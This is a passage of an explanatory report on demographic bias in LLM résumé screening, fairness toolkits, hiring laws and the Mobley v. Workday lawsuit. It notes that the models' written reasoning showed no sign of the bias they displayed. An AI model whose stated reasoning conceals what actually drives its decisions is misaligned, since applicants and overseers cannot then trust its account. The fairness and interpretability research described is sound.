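In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found larger gaps in a different direction. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open ones. When they added realistic details to the task, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over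 white candidates and women over men. The small hiring test in *AgentFairBench* found gaps in the same direction.

The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. An embedding model ranks by similarity of text, while companies train chat models further to avoid offensive answers, which might push them in the other direction. The task matters too. Karvonen and Marks found that the same models became more biased in more realistic settings, so a test on a bare résumé may underestimate the gap in an employer's actual system. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and their gaps may differ in size or direction.

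### Do instructions or changes inside the model help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had suggested that this could remove the gaps, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed that it could work in simple tests, but it failed once they added the realistic details. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help either, because it showed no sign of bias.

Removing names isn't enough, because a college or other subtle cues can act as proxies for protected traits. These proxies are harder to find in free text than in a table, where a developer can at least list the columns.

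Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. They compared these numbers for texts associated with different races and sexes to find a direction along which the groups differ. Then, while the model read a résumé, they set the numbers' position along that direction to the same neutral value for every applicant. This cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%, with little loss of ability on other tasks.

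The method needs no record of an applicant's race or sex when the model makes its decision, so it avoids the separate cutoffs that US law forbids on hiring tests. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer could use it on an open model it runs itself but not on a commercial model it reaches over the internet.

### Which toolkit methods carry over

A language model that reads résumés has no table of features, and it often gives an answer instead of a score. The toolkits' metrics survive this change better than their mitigation algorithms do:

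| Toolkit method | What it needs | If the employer rents a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates and impact ratios | Decisions and applicants' groups | Works |
| Gaps in true positive rates | The same, plus a record of who was qualified | Works if the record exists |
| Reweighing | Labelled training records | Only if the employer can train the model further |
| Reductions | Control over training | Usually impossible |
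| Group thresholds | A score and a group for each applicant | Possible if the model gives scores, but unlawful on hiring tests by race or sex |

Newer libraries are meant to fill the gap. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *LangFair*, describe a free Python library that staff of CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company, maintain. They argue that standard test questions reveal little about a particular use, because a model's bias depends heavily on the instructions it gets. LangFair therefore works from the user's own prompts, in four steps:

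1. The user supplies prompts from the real task, such as a request to summarise a candidate's strengths.
2. The library searches them for words that mention a protected group.
3. If it finds any, it makes copies that differ only in those words, for example "he" and "she", and sends all versions to the model.
4. It compares the answers by how positive they sound and how similar their wording is.

When the model's output is a category, LangFair calculates the same metrics as the older toolkits for selection rates, false negatives and false positives. Because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways, the example code in a companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), generates 25 answers to each prompt.

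LangFair needs only the model's answers, so an employer can use it on a rented model. It measures gaps but does not reduce them. Its built-in search covers words for gender, race and ethnicity, which résumés seldom contain. To test the effect of names or colleges, the user would have to supply a list of substitutes. The library's automatic mode, which chooses the metrics, handles only written text, not decisions about applicants. It could also encourage the box-ticking that researchers saw among users of the older toolkits.

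*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) collects recent methods for reducing bias in language models in one package. It works with the Hugging Face library, which developers use to run open models, so it mainly suits people who run a model themselves.

### Testing duties elsewhere

Few other rules require employers to measure outcomes. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. These laws may persuade careful employers to test their software, but neither requires them to publish impact ratios.

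The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk and requires its developers to examine their data for possible bias. The Act does not require an impact ratio or a public table of results by group.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against the software company Workday may produce evidence that employers don't publish. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. The judge rejected his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim go ahead, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*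 (2026).

Local Law 144 imposes duties on employers but not on vendors. The plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday want to hold the vendor responsible. They say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, far more than any published audit has covered.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. She reasoned that statistics can prove the overall effect of a single policy even if some units show no effect, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Pooled data can therefore help plaintiffs in court, even though they can hide a gap at one employer in a published audit. In June 2026 a judge kept the California law claims in the case, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out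 Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a nationwide class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages.

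Workday offers one comparison of outcomes, in which applicants described the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway and the comparison relies on applicants' memories rather than selection rates. A stronger test would compare each group's selection rate at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on, which would require data on applicants' race, sex and age.

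No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's November arguments on 9 March 2027.
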